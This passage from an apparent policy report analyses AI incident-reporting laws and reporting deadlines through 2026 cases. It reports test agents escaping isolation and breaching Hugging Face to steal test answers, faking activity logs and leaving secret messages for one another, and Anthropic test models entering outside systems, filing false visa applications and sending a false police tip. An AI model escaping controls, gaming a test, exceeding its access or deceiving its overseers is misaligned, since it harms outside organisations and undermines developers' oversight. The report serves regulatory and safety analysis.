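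Cyber laws mostly require companies to report unauthorised access or disruption. Under the GDPR, a breach has occurred once an intruder has seen personal data, even if the intruder never uses it. NIS2 covers incidents that have caused, or are "capable of causing", severe disruption or financial loss, and lets companies report near misses voluntarily. A security team can usually establish these facts from its own records within a day or two. Establishing whether a model has demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk is much harder.

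But cyber laws place the duty to report on the organisation that the intruder broke into. That organisation may not know who or what the intruder was, as happened at Hugging Face.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack. It had switched off some of the usual safeguards for the test and had tried to isolate the models from the internet. The models were working as agents, which take long series of actions on their own. Without being told to, they escaped the isolation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a public platform for sharing AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test. The most active was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

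The dates below come from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), OpenAI's first public statement (2026), and its later account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What each company knew and said |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent using the internet without permission and exchanging messages with other agents. |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after agents cause an outage. The leaders handling it do not know about the message exchange. Testing later resumes. |
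| 11–12 July | Over a weekend, the agents break into Hugging Face's servers. |
| 13–16 July | Hugging Face detects the intrusion and contains it. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the breach and says that it has told law enforcement. It does not know which model was responsible. |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate its agents' activity. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the breach. |
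| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible, having notified Hugging Face. |
| 28 July | OpenAI adds that the models also used four accounts on four other services during the incident. |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its full technical report. |

Before 20 July, nobody knew the whole story. Hugging Face knew that an autonomous agent had attacked it, but thought the model might be a commercial one with its safeguards broken or a freely available one with no safeguards. Some people at OpenAI had known since May that agents were getting onto the internet, but the company did not know that these agents had attacked Hugging Face.

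Hugging Face could therefore have reported the break-in to an authority, but not the most important fact about it, that an American developer had lost control of an unreleased model. Only OpenAI could have reported that, and only a law aimed at AI developers would have required it to. OpenAI did announce its involvement within a day of making the connection. It also told Bloomberg that it had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

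### Whether the breach met the Californian definition

Three of SB 53's four categories are easy to rule out because the breach injured nobody and the known damage was far below $1 billion. Arnold and Llerena therefore test the breach against the fourth category, deception, which requires three elements.

The first element is that the model used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert its controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena think this is arguable. The agents got around OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers. But one could also say they simply used every available means of solving the task, and in July the public didn't know whether they had tried to hide anything. The evidence has since become stronger, because it now includes faked logs, which look like deception on almost any definition. In late August the non-profit METR published an independent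 investigation, which found that agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

The second element is that the behaviour occurred outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. KQED reads this exclusion broadly, reporting that the law expressly leaves out the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read it more narrowly. OpenAI designed the evaluation to elicit hacking on a set task in a closed environment and, as far as they know, OpenAI had not planned for an attack on a real company.

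The narrower reading fits the text better. The exclusion covers an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior", which in the statute means deceiving the developer. A hacking test is not designed to elicit deception, even if the model deceives someone while taking it. OpenAI's August account also describes agents evading its restrictions in May and June during training runs, which were not evaluations.

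The third element, which Arnold and Llerena consider the hardest to satisfy, is that the deception demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. Better hacking ability increases the potential harm, but so do most improvements in AI models, and a breach with little financial damage and no injuries falls far short of 50 deaths.

It can also be argued that the breach had to be reported. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk expressly mentions cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, and the agents did both. OpenAI itself called the breach a "warning shot" for the world. The breach lacked scale, but the third element requires evidence of increased risk, not a large harm. A lawyer could argue either position in good faith, and under SB 53 the developer's lawyer decides first.

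At the 10 August hearing, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold" for a report. He told the legislators that what the state knew about the recent incidents came from voluntary public disclosure. When Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan asked whether the reporting portal had received anything, Snow said his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic, and gave no number. He did not go through the elements of the definition, and he spoke 16 days before OpenAI and METR published their findings. OpenAI's witness, John Lindsay, said at the same hearing that he could not yet give a "categorical legal or policy classification" of the event.

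A loss of control that injures a single person is reportable. Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, complained that the law left "gaping holes" and incorrectly described it as covering a loss of control only if one could foresee 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Her mistake supports one of Arnold and Llerena's criticisms. The definition combines contested conditions that must all hold at once, and a company often can't tell whether they do until it has investigated. Arnold and Llerena argue that a report is meant to produce that information, so the law shouldn't demand it beforehand.

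A Cal OES spokesperson later defended the outcome, telling Mission Local that the law is not meant to make AI companies report every security incident they are involved in. That principle is reasonable for incidents such as a stolen laptop, which don't concern an AI regulator, but it is less persuasive when the company's own model carried out the intrusion.

The answer under EU law is also uncertain. The breach killed nobody and shut down no infrastructure, so it would most likely be reportable, if at all, as serious harm to property. *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, classes the breach as direct harm to property, but the AI Act, unlike the OECD's definition, requires such harm to be serious. The most active model had also never been on the market, and most of the Act's duties for general-purpose models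 begin once a model is placed there. The voluntary Code of Practice, which sets a five-day limit for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, seems to fit this case better than either statute.

### The argument for reporting near misses

Agents had been reaching the internet without permission since May, before the break-in. Mission Local reports that Reuters later linked OpenAI to another incident that month, in which autonomous agents hijacked a German website. If California had required developers to report any loss of control, even a harmless one, within 15 days, and OpenAI had recognised the unauthorised internet access in late May as a loss of control, Cal OES would have heard about it by mid-June, about four weeks before the agents attacked Hugging Face.

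OpenAI might still have failed to report the incident, because the people who saw the activity in May did not get its significance across to the leaders who handled the July outage. A legal duty might have helped by giving staff a reason to pass such observations to someone responsible for classifying them. Even with a report in hand, Cal OES might not have known what to do with it, since Snow said in August that his office was still writing its procedures for such cases.

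The stronger evidence for wider reporting is that OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to discover incidents of its own. Guru told the hearing that Anthropic responded to the disclosure by reviewing about 141,000 of its test logs, and found three cases in which its models had entered the systems of real organisations. An outside partner running the tests had left an internet connection open by mistake. Nobody at Anthropic had noticed, and the organisations learned of it only after the review. If the law had left OpenAI's incident secret, Anthropic's would probably have gone undiscovered for longer.

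Arnold and Llerena add that a government would learn little from a law limited to mass harm, because a disaster that kills 50 people will be in the news anyway. They would make loss of control and the theft of a model reportable even when no harm follows. More generally, they want reporting to depend on how much an event would change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. Reportable events would include unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking, and failures of a company's safety or security measures. They also want the rules to cover models that a company uses only internally, which are often its most capable and may run with fewer safeguards.

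Other dangerous industries already collect near misses systematically. Sidhu and colleagues find no widely adopted equivalent for AI.

#### Too many reports

Models misbehave in small ways all the time, and a rule that covered every instance could produce more reports than a regulator could review. The breach shows how hard these instances would be to count. Mission Local reports that around 1,200 agents found the hidden message exchange and 700 joined the attack, which could count as one incident or 700. Sidhu and colleagues list this kind of question among the field's unsolved problems. Lindsay said investigators were working through billions of agent actions.

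Arnold and Llerena propose limiting the volume of reports by requiring less for less serious events. Companies could report routine cases periodically, in anonymised and aggregated form, and send immediate notices only for the few that need a fast response. Regulators could drop a type of event from the reporting list once they understood it. This seems workable for failures that stay inside a company. Arnold and Llerena also suggest that even events like the Hugging Face breach might allow a more relaxed timetable. That is harder to accept, because a week after announcing its involvement, OpenAI was still finding accounts on other companies' services that its models had used, and the owners of those accounts needed to know quickly.

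#### Vague terms

"Near miss" and "loss of control" have no settled meaning for AI, but a company facing a fine needs firmer definitions. If an agent opens a file it should not have opened and then stops, it is hard to say whether the developer lost control. Lindsay told the legislators that "loss of control" has technical and legal meanings, which depend on factors such as whether the model was pursuing its assigned objective and whether humans could contain it.

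Arnold and Llerena answer that a regulator should have the power to define the terms and revise them as it learns. They would also make loss of control or deception sufficient, but not necessary, to require a report. Legislators could avoid much of the difficulty by borrowing from cyber law and requiring a report when a model enters a system that its developer had not authorised it to enter. Whether this happened is a question of fact that can usually be established from the logs. This trigger would have covered the Hugging Face breach, the three Anthropic cases and probably the activity in May, without anyone having to decide whether a model had meant to deceive.

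#### Cost, and the fear of discouraging tests

Reporting takes staff time, and the people who understand an incident best are usually busy containing it. Arnold and Llerena propose a simple notice at first, followed by a fuller report once the incident is over or when officials ask for one. They point out that most of the work is producing the information, which a careful developer has to do anyway.

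Another objection is that companies may look less hard for dangerous behaviour if they must report whatever they find. Safety testing consists largely of provoking models to misbehave, and treating each success as an incident would be perverse. Legislators have responded by excluding tests. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the federal AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill introduced on 23 July, would require reports of events such as 10 deaths, $100 million in damage or a loss of control, but only if they occur outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". Its sponsors cited the Hugging Face breach as an example of the danger, although the exclusion, read literally, could leave that breach unreported.

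The exclusion is sound as long as the behaviour stays inside the test. If a model leaves the test environment and reaches a stranger's computer, it makes no difference to the stranger that a test was under way. A law could exempt behaviour that a test was designed to provoke but still cover anything that escaped the test environment. Arnold and Llerena would set a legal minimum for risk assessments to stop companies from simply testing less.

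### Proposals to widen SB 53

On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law requiring AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI had opposed Senator Scott Wiener's first AI safety bill, SB 1047, and supported SB 53 only after the governor signed it.

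OpenAI wants the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation. Developers would have to monitor them for serious incidents, which OpenAI describes as "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development.

This wording would cover the Hugging Face breach without any argument about deception or catastrophe. Because it includes the word "could", it might also cover some near misses. But it applies only to threats to third parties. In July the agents also took over part of OpenAI's own research network, and a similar event that never threatened an outsider would probably remain private. A regulator could learn almost as much from that event about whether a developer can control its models as from one that did threaten outsiders.

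Some critics suspect a commercial motive. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, says the proposed requirements could create a "moat" around established companies because smaller rivals would struggle to pay for the extra staff and monitoring, though he accepts that the protections might be necessary. His objection applies mainly to the monitoring and security requirements, which OpenAI says have been expensive for it too. Filing a short notice costs little by comparison, and SB 53 applies only to companies that can afford to train a frontier model.

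Wiener believes that SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the breach. He has a fair case, because the bill's reportable events included a model acting on its own without a user's request and a critical failure of technical controls, which describe the breach well. But the event also had to demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm, such as mass casualties. OpenAI's lawyers could have disputed this, much as they could dispute the third element of SB 53's deception category.

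California has since produced several plans but has apparently not changed the definition. OpenAI made its request in the last days of the legislative session. On 30 August the Assembly voted 67 to 6 for a bill on independent verification organisations, which has since become law, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813*. The law adds a new chapter to a different legal code and does not amend SB 53. The state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has opened an investigation into the breach, even though nobody was required to report it.

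In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new AI safety rules, including a version of the "kill switch" he had rejected two years earlier (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). Legislators questioned AI executives again on 27 October, at an oversight hearing on SB 53. Bauer-Kahan promised a "comprehensive" package of bills as soon as the Legislature returned (Leathley, 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*). Two weeks later, Singer, Bateman and colleagues urged California to make sure the government receives enough information on serious incidents, in a study of how to put SB 53 into practice (2026, *Trust but Verify*).

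On 18 November, the governor's office announced its next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Newsom leaves office in January 2027. In late November he was considering a special legislative session but wanted legislative leaders to agree first (Focal News, *Newsom Weighs Special Session on AI Safety*, 2026). By early December he was planning an executive order that would let agencies prepare for new AI safety laws before the Legislature passed them (Wolffe, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*, 2026).

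An order of that kind can prepare Cal OES for more reports, but only the Legislature can change the definition of a critical safety incident. Starting by January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend yearly updates to SB 53's definitions of "frontier" models and companies, but the law does not require it to reconsider which events those companies must report.

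## When the clock starts

New York will give AI developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California gives them 15 days. A report to New York could still arrive later than a report to California about the same event. The order depends on when each reporting period starts, which companies can partly control.

### Five possible starting points

Suppose a company sells an AI agent that manages prescriptions for a chain of clinics. On day 0, the agent doubles a patient's dose of a blood thinner. The patient is soon hospitalized with internal bleeding, and the agent's logs record both the dose and the admission. On day 3, a monitoring program flags the log entry. On day 10, an engineer reads the flagged entry and concludes that the agent probably caused the bleeding. On day 30, the company's lawyers decide that the event meets the legal definition of a reportable incident.

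Legislators could start the clock at any of these points:

- Occurrence: the harm happens, whether or not anyone knows (day 0).
- Detection: a person or a program picks up a sign of it (day 3).
- Reasonable belief: someone at the company has enough facts to think that an incident probably happened (day 10).
- Established causal link: the company has worked out that its product caused the harm. The engineer has a probable link on day 10, but proof could take months.
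- Formal decision: someone with authority concludes that the event is legally reportable (day 30).

Most of the main cyber, drug and AI rules define the start of the reporting period using a word such as "aware" or "discover", which could mean detection, belief or something close to a decision. None of them counts from when the incident occurs, since the deadline could then pass before anyone knew there was something to report.

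### What the rules say

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act sets two starting points for the reporting deadline. The provider must report immediately once it has established a causal link between its system and a serious incident, or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link". It must report no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident.

The Act doesn't define "aware", but its 15-day limit makes sense only if a provider becomes aware when it knows about the harm and the system's possible part in it. The limit then caps the time the provider can spend investigating the cause. An event is a serious incident only if the AI system led to the harm, so a provider could argue that it isn't aware of one until it has established that link. But the report is due immediately once the link is established, so the 15-day limit would never matter under that reading. The AI Act closely follows the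 EU's reporting rule for medical devices, and EU guidance on that rule counts from the day the first employee receives information about a potentially serious incident.

The Commission published draft guidance on Article 73 in September 2025 and took comments until 7 November. The draft counts the 15 days from awareness of the incident, according to *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025), a summary by the law firm Freshfields. A provider that can't tell within the two-day limit whether a disruption of infrastructure is irreversible should, under the draft, file an initial report anyway. The draft also makes breaches of fundamental rights reportable only if they are serious and affect many people. If a hiring program discriminates, the clock would presumably start only when the provider recognises a pattern, perhaps long after the first unfair rejection.

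Under the draft, a customer can also start the clock. Freshfields explains that an organisation using a high-risk system must tell the provider within 24 hours of identifying a serious incident. If a doctor at the clinic realised on day 1 that the agent had doubled the dose, the company would hear by day 2. Its 15 days would end on day 17, even if its engineer had not yet opened the flag.

California's SB 53 requires developers to report within 15 days of "discovering the critical safety incident" but doesn't define discovery. An engineer who reads the log has discovered what happened, but "critical safety incident" is a legal category with contested conditions. A developer could argue that it discovers one only when its lawyers conclude that those conditions are met.

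New York's legislators dealt with this problem more directly. According to the insurance publisher IRMI, the 72 hours under the amended RAISE Act run from "a determination" that a critical safety incident has occurred, or from when the developer learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. The Act doesn't say that the earlier of the two counts, so a developer might claim that it can wait for its own determination. A court would probably reject that reading, because it would make the words about reasonable belief pointless.

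Each of the older reporting systems has had to decide how much checking a company may do before the clock starts:

- The GDPR gives an organisation 72 hours after it has "become aware" of a breach of personal data. Guidance from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, says this means a "reasonable degree of certainty" that an incident has compromised personal data. An organisation that receives a warning may first carry out a short investigation to find out whether there was a breach at all.
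- CIRCIA, the American law on critical infrastructure, counts 72 hours from when the company "reasonably believes" that a covered incident has occurred. In its 2024 draft rule, CISA said it expected the preliminary analysis to take hours rather than days, and technical staff rather than executives to carry it out.
- The SEC's clock waits for the company's own decision that an incident is material, but the company must decide "without unreasonable delay" after discovering the incident. The SEC gave examples of what would be unreasonable, such as putting off a board committee's meeting on the question beyond the time it would normally take to convene.

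Drug safety has the strictest rule for starting the clock. It starts on "day zero", when anyone working for the company first has the four facts required for a valid case. EU guidance includes sales representatives and contractors. If a doctor tells a sales representative about a patient's liver failure on a Friday, and the representative passes it on the following Thursday, the company has used six of its 15 days. Drug companies therefore train staff outside their safety teams to forward such remarks, usually within a day.

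A rule like that depends on facts that an ordinary employee can recognise. A sales representative can recognise a patient, a drug and a reaction without legal training, but few engineers could say whether a log shows "materially increased catastrophic risk", one of the conditions in SB 53. If legislators wanted a day zero for AI, they would have to tie it to something as easy to recognise, such as a model's unauthorised entry into a computer system.

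### The same event under each rule

The table applies each rule to the dates in the clinic example, as if the rule covered the event. It assumes no public holidays. Each number is the day the first report would be due.

| Rule and time limit | Counting from the monitor's flag (day 3) | Counting from the engineer's reading (day 10) | Counting from the lawyers' decision (day 30) | Most likely due date |
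|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73: 15 days | 18 | 25 | 45 | At once after day 10, and by day 25 at the latest |
| SB 53: 15 days | 18 | 25 | 45 | Day 25, though a developer could argue for day 45 |
| RAISE Act: 72 hours | 6 | 13 | 33 | Day 13 |
| GDPR: 72 hours | 6 | 13 | 33 | Day 13, or slightly later if the engineer needs to check |
| CIRCIA: 72 hours | 6 | 13 | 33 | Day 13 |
| SEC: four business days | 9 | 16 | 36 | Day 36, unless the decision took unreasonably long |
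| Serious drug reaction: 15 days | 18 | 25 | 45 | Day 25 |

Under every rule that lets a company wait for the lawyers' decision, waiting makes the report due 20 days later. That holds for the SEC deadline in this example, though weekends could change it. The delay is almost seven times as long as a 72-hour deadline. New York's 72 hours, counted from the lawyers' decision, would end eight days after California's 15 days counted from the engineer's reading. The EU's proposal to lengthen the GDPR limit from 72 to 96 hours would move each due date by only one day.

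A company can lose those 20 days in good faith. Its lawyers may be waiting for the patient's medical records, or the definition may be unclear. But a company that wants more time can easily stall by asking for another memo or pushing the meeting to next week, and an outsider would struggle to tell deliberate delay from innocent delay.

Telling companies to decide without "unreasonable delay" helps only if a regulator is willing to argue afterwards about what was reasonable. Under the firmer American rules for consumer products, a manufacturer that receives information suggesting a dangerous defect normally has up to 10 working days to investigate, and must report within 24 hours once it has reportable information. After the 10 days, the Consumer Product Safety Commission treats the manufacturer as knowing whatever a diligent investigation would have found. In the clinic example, the investigation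 would have to end on day 24 and the report would be due on day 25, whether or not the lawyers had finished. AI legislators could copy this approach, which gives companies time to investigate but no benefit from delay.

### Anthropic's disclosures, July to October 2026

In the clinic example, a monitor catches the problem in three days. The incidents Anthropic disclosed in 2026 went unnoticed for weeks or months, until the company searched the records of old test runs.

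| Incident | When it happened | When Anthropic found it | When it told those affected | When it published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models enter the systems of three organisations during hacking tests | From April | 24 July | From 27 July | 30 July |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 enters outside systems in a similar test | January | August | By 9 September | 9 September |
| A test model submits 20 false visa applications | One in May, 19 in August | Late September | 8 October | 9 October |
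| Claude Haiku 4.5 sends a false tip to the Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October |

The first search was Anthropic's review after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the review began on 23 July and had found all three incidents by the next day. On Monday 27 July, the company notified Irregular, the partner that had built the test environments, and began contacting the three organisations. It had reached two of them by 30 July.

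That first search missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found them in August while collecting records for METR's upcoming investigation. They included a fourth break-in, from January, which had gone unnoticed for more than six months. In its 9 September report, Anthropic attributed the miss to the volume of records and its wish to disclose quickly. It also withdrew part of its July explanation, saying it should not have made such strong claims about what the models had believed.

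Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The company found no other case "of similar or worse severity", though this wording does not rule out milder ones.

A month later, Anthropic disclosed the milder cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), including models submitting sensitive forms on real websites. The company judged the impact minimal and didn't name the organisations, partly at their request.

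According to a State Department official cited in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026), a test model submitted one visa application in May and 19 in August through the department's public form. The department processed none of them. The Philadelphia police said they learned of the false tip about an unsolved murder when Anthropic contacted them, and then found it in the website's records, marked as spam (Fortune, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). CBS News dates that contact to 7 October (*Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*, 2026).

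#### Where the delay came from

City authorities criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report the tip, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The dates suggest that most of the delay was in finding the tip rather than reporting it. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that the company found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, which fits the "late September" in the White House's account. Of the 81 days between the tip and the call to the police, 72 had passed before anyone at Anthropic knew about the tip, and the company took another nine days to call.

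Nine days was slow for such a short message, but a shorter reporting deadline would have done little about the larger delay. The false tip injured nobody and almost certainly falls outside the reporting laws. If it had been reportable, a 15-day limit counted from discovery would have ended on 13 October, and Anthropic would have met it with six days to spare. Anthropic would have missed a 72-hour limit, which would have ended on 1 October, by six days, and even if it had met that limit, the police would have waited 75 days.

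### The White House demand for immediate disclosure

On 9 October the White House's AI task force, called the Super Intelligence Force, responded in a public statement that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm. It called this "not optional" and said it would not tolerate delayed notification. Officials told Curi and colleagues that they were now requiring all AI companies to report incidents, which had until then been voluntary, at least in name.

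Curi and colleagues point out that the statement named no penalty and no means of enforcement. It also didn't define an incident, say which office should receive the reports, or specify when the count for "immediately" starts. If it starts at discovery, Anthropic was already late, since it had found the incidents in late September and contacted the task force on the day of the statement. If it starts at occurrence, no company could comply in a case like these.

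The task force cited no statute either. It referred to a memorandum of understanding that the government had signed with the leading AI companies, so the demand looks more like a strict reading of a voluntary agreement than a new law. Companies may comply anyway, because the chair of the Federal Trade Commission and a senior Pentagon official help lead the task force, and few AI developers would want to antagonize both. But the statement would give a company very little help in deciding whether to report an ambiguous event in its logs, or by when.

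### Does a company know what is in its unread logs?

A company is not aware, in the ordinary sense of the word, of what a log contains if no employee has read it. A company knows things through people, and the law generally treats it as knowing what its employees learn in the course of their work. On this view, Anthropic became aware of the false tip on 28 September, although the record had been on its computers since July.

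Someone may have seen part of the evidence earlier, though. Greg Casar, a Texas congressman, and 21 other members of Congress wrote to Anthropic on 10 August about the three July disclosures. Casar (2026) asked when the company had learned of each incident and what its internal rules were for reporting such incidents to its leaders. Casar wrote again on 2 September, complaining that Anthropic had left several questions unanswered. These included whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had noticed unusual activity, such as unexpected network traffic, before 23 July, and whether anyone had been responsible for reading the network logs.

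Anthropic had already said on 30 July that neither company knew of the open internet connection until its review. That doesn't fully answer Casar, because a person can see strange traffic without realising what it means. A rule modelled on drug safety would have started the clock for OpenAI in May, when the team saw its agents exchanging messages. Under a "reasonable belief" rule, the start date would depend on how much the team understood.

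Alerts are harder to classify than logs. In the clinic example, the monitor's flag sits unopened for a week. The company built the monitor to detect such problems, so it seems odd for the clock to start only when an engineer opens the flag. American drug rules count from a company's "initial receipt" of information, so a complaint that arrives in its mailbox on a Friday evening arguably starts the clock even if nobody opens it until Monday. Legislators could treat an alert from a company's own monitor the same way. But monitors raise many false alarms, and a company facing a 72-hour limit on every alert might make its monitors less sensitive.

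The question will become more pressing as AI systems review more of the records. Claude, rather than a person, reviewed the 9.2 million records in Anthropic's wider search. If a model notes in its review of a log that an incident has occurred, but no employee reads the note, it is unclear whether the clock has started under rules that refer to a company's "awareness".

### A duty to look

Reporting duties may discourage developers from reading logs as well as from testing, since a developer that reads no logs can truthfully say it was unaware of any incident. Anthropic searched its logs without being required to and published what it found, and there is no sign that it avoided looking to escape a duty. But it acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that, although it had watched some high-risk tests live, it had generally run automated reviews only afterward,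 on a sample of test records.

Other laws already require companies to look for problems. In the EU, drug companies must search the medical literature at least weekly for reports of side effects and regularly screen the websites they run. Under the GDPR, organisations should have measures to establish quickly whether a breach has occurred. Article 72 of the AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform in use. SB 53 is weaker. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that covers how they identify critical safety incidents, but they choose the method themselves.

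Legislators can also start the clock when a company should have known about an incident. American privacy rules for health data treat a breach as discovered on the first day the organisation knew of it, or would have known of it "by exercising reasonable diligence". This removes the incentive to stay ignorant. But people argue about diligence after the harm is done, when the relevant log entry looks obvious. Companies also can't easily plan for a deadline if a regulator may later decide that the clock started earlier than they thought.

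The simplest objection to a duty to look is the amount of material. Nobody can read 481 million records, and automated monitors make mistakes. In Anthropic's own tests, one set of monitors would have missed the incident that worried the company most. A duty to look therefore can't require companies to find everything. A general duty to search logs would also raise privacy concerns, because it would mean searching customers' conversations. Legislators could start with test runs and companies' internal use of their models, where this objection is much weaker and where all the incidents in the table took place.

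A third worry is that companies would keep fewer logs. Lawmakers could respond by requiring them to keep logs for a minimum period, as the AI Act will do for high-risk systems, but the Act's minimum is only six months. Anthropic found the January break-in in August, by which time a company that deleted its logs after six months would have had no record of it.

A basic search seems to take modest effort for a large developer. Anthropic needed about a day to find three incidents in 141,006 runs, once it had a reason to look. If a law had required developers to scan their test records every 30 days for unauthorised contact with outside systems, a scan that recognised the false police tip would have found it by 17 August, six weeks before Anthropic did. Cutting the reporting deadline from 15 days to 72 hours would have saved six days.

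An earlier search might also have prevented some of the harm. Nobody at Anthropic noticed the first false visa application, which was submitted in May. The other 19 followed in August.

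## How short deadlines affect the number and accuracy of reports

A longer deadline gives a company more time to check the facts after it notices a possible incident, but keeps everyone else uninformed for longer. A shorter deadline should therefore lead to more reports and earlier ones, but with more mistakes in them. Much of the evidence from drugs, medical devices and cyber security is about whether companies meet their deadlines, not whether a shorter or longer deadline would work better.

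### The case for short deadlines

The usual argument for a short deadline is that an early warning lets other people act. If an AI agent doubles a patient's dose at one clinic, other clinics using the agent can switch it off on day 3 instead of day 15.

California keeps incident reports confidential, so an early report there protects other customers only if the state or the developer then warns them. The warning also has to contain something they can use. A clinic can't work out which function to turn off from a notice that an agent "behaved unexpectedly". False warnings also do harm, because a clinic that shuts down a working system goes back to writing prescriptions by hand, which also leads to errors.

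Supporters also argue that evidence disappears. Companies overwrite logs, employees forget details, and engineers update the model, after which the version that failed may be hard to test. This is true, but notifying a regulator doesn't by itself preserve evidence. Legislators can protect evidence more directly, as the AI Act does by requiring notice of changes to a failed system. In a small company, reporting may take up the time of the engineer who should be saving the logs. The regulator does at least learn from an early report that there is evidence to ask for, which matters if the company deletes its logs after a month.

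The remaining argument is that delay encourages concealment, and drug makers have concealed dangers before. *Consequences to patients, clinicians, and manufacturers when very serious adverse drug reactions*, a study of 15 drugs and one device, found that for ten of the products, the FDA appeared to have overlooked dangers and the manufacturers appeared to have hidden them. Three manufacturers paid $1.7 billion in criminal fines over four drugs, partly for failing to tell the FDA and doctors about serious reactions. In another case, lawyers discovered in 2010 that a manufacturer's 1993 report had described systemic fibrosis, a scarring of tissue, in mice given gadodiamide, a contrast agent for medical scans.

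A shorter deadline probably would not have stopped any of this. American drug makers already had a 15-day limit, and a company that keeps quiet about a danger for years is unlikely to behave better because the limit is three days. A short limit makes a milder kind of concealment harder, since lawyers have less time to soften an engineer's plain account, but it also gives staff a stronger reason not to conclude that an incident has happened.

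### A worked example

Suppose AI companies notice 1,000 suspected incidents a month, of which 20 are real. They can rule out half of the 980 false alarms within 72 hours and 95% within 15 days. They report everything they haven't ruled out. The regulator has enough staff to examine 60 reports a month.

| | 72-hour limit | 15-day limit |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms ruled out in time | 490 | 931 |
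| False alarms reported | 490 | 49 |
| Real incidents reported | 20 | 20 |
| Total reports | 510 | 69 |
| Share of reports that are real | 4% | 29% |
| Real incidents among 60 reports picked at random | About 2 | About 17 |

If the regulator picks reports at random, it examines two real incidents under the shorter deadline instead of 17, but it reaches those two up to 12 days sooner.

Whether that is a bad bargain depends on how long incidents last. Suppose each real incident does harm at a steady rate until the regulator examines the report and stops it, or until it ends by itself after *T* days. If the regulator acts on the day of the deadline, and *T* is more than 15, the number of days of harm it prevents each month is:

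72-hour limit: 2.35 × (*T* − 3)

15-day limit: 17.39 × (*T* − 15)

The two limits prevent the same amount of harm when *T*, the time an incident would last, is about 17 days. For incidents that would last 90 days, the 72-hour limit prevents about 205 days of harm and the 15-day limit about 1,304. For incidents that would last ten days, the 72-hour limit prevents about 16 days of harm, and the 15-day limit prevents none because every report arrives too late. This fits the older systems fairly well, since an intruder can copy a company's files and leave within a week, while a drug with an undiscovered side effect may stay on sale for years.

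Regulators would start with the reports that mention a death rather than choose at random. But to find all 20 real incidents by examining only 60 of the 510 reports, the regulator would have to set aside 92% of the false alarms without examining them. The companies, which had access to the logs, ruled out only half of the false alarms in the same three days.

The example also assumes that companies use the extra time honestly and never dismiss a real incident, which favours the longer deadline. However, under the 15-day limit, companies would have to dismiss nearly 18 of the 20 real incidents, through dishonesty or carelessness, before the regulator did as badly as it does with random checks under the 72-hour limit.

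Follow-up reports make a bigger difference. Companies that report within 72 hours can keep investigating, and by day 15 they will have ruled out another 441 false alarms. If they have to withdraw those reports, the regulator ends up with the same 69 cases as under the longer deadline, and has had early notice of all of them. It can act immediately on anything that looks urgent and leave the rest until the withdrawals arrive. However, companies have to file 510 notices and 441 withdrawals, and the regulator has to sort them. If the law makes amendments optional, as California's does, the 441 mistaken reports could stay in the regulator's files indefinitely.

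### Late reports on drugs and medical devices

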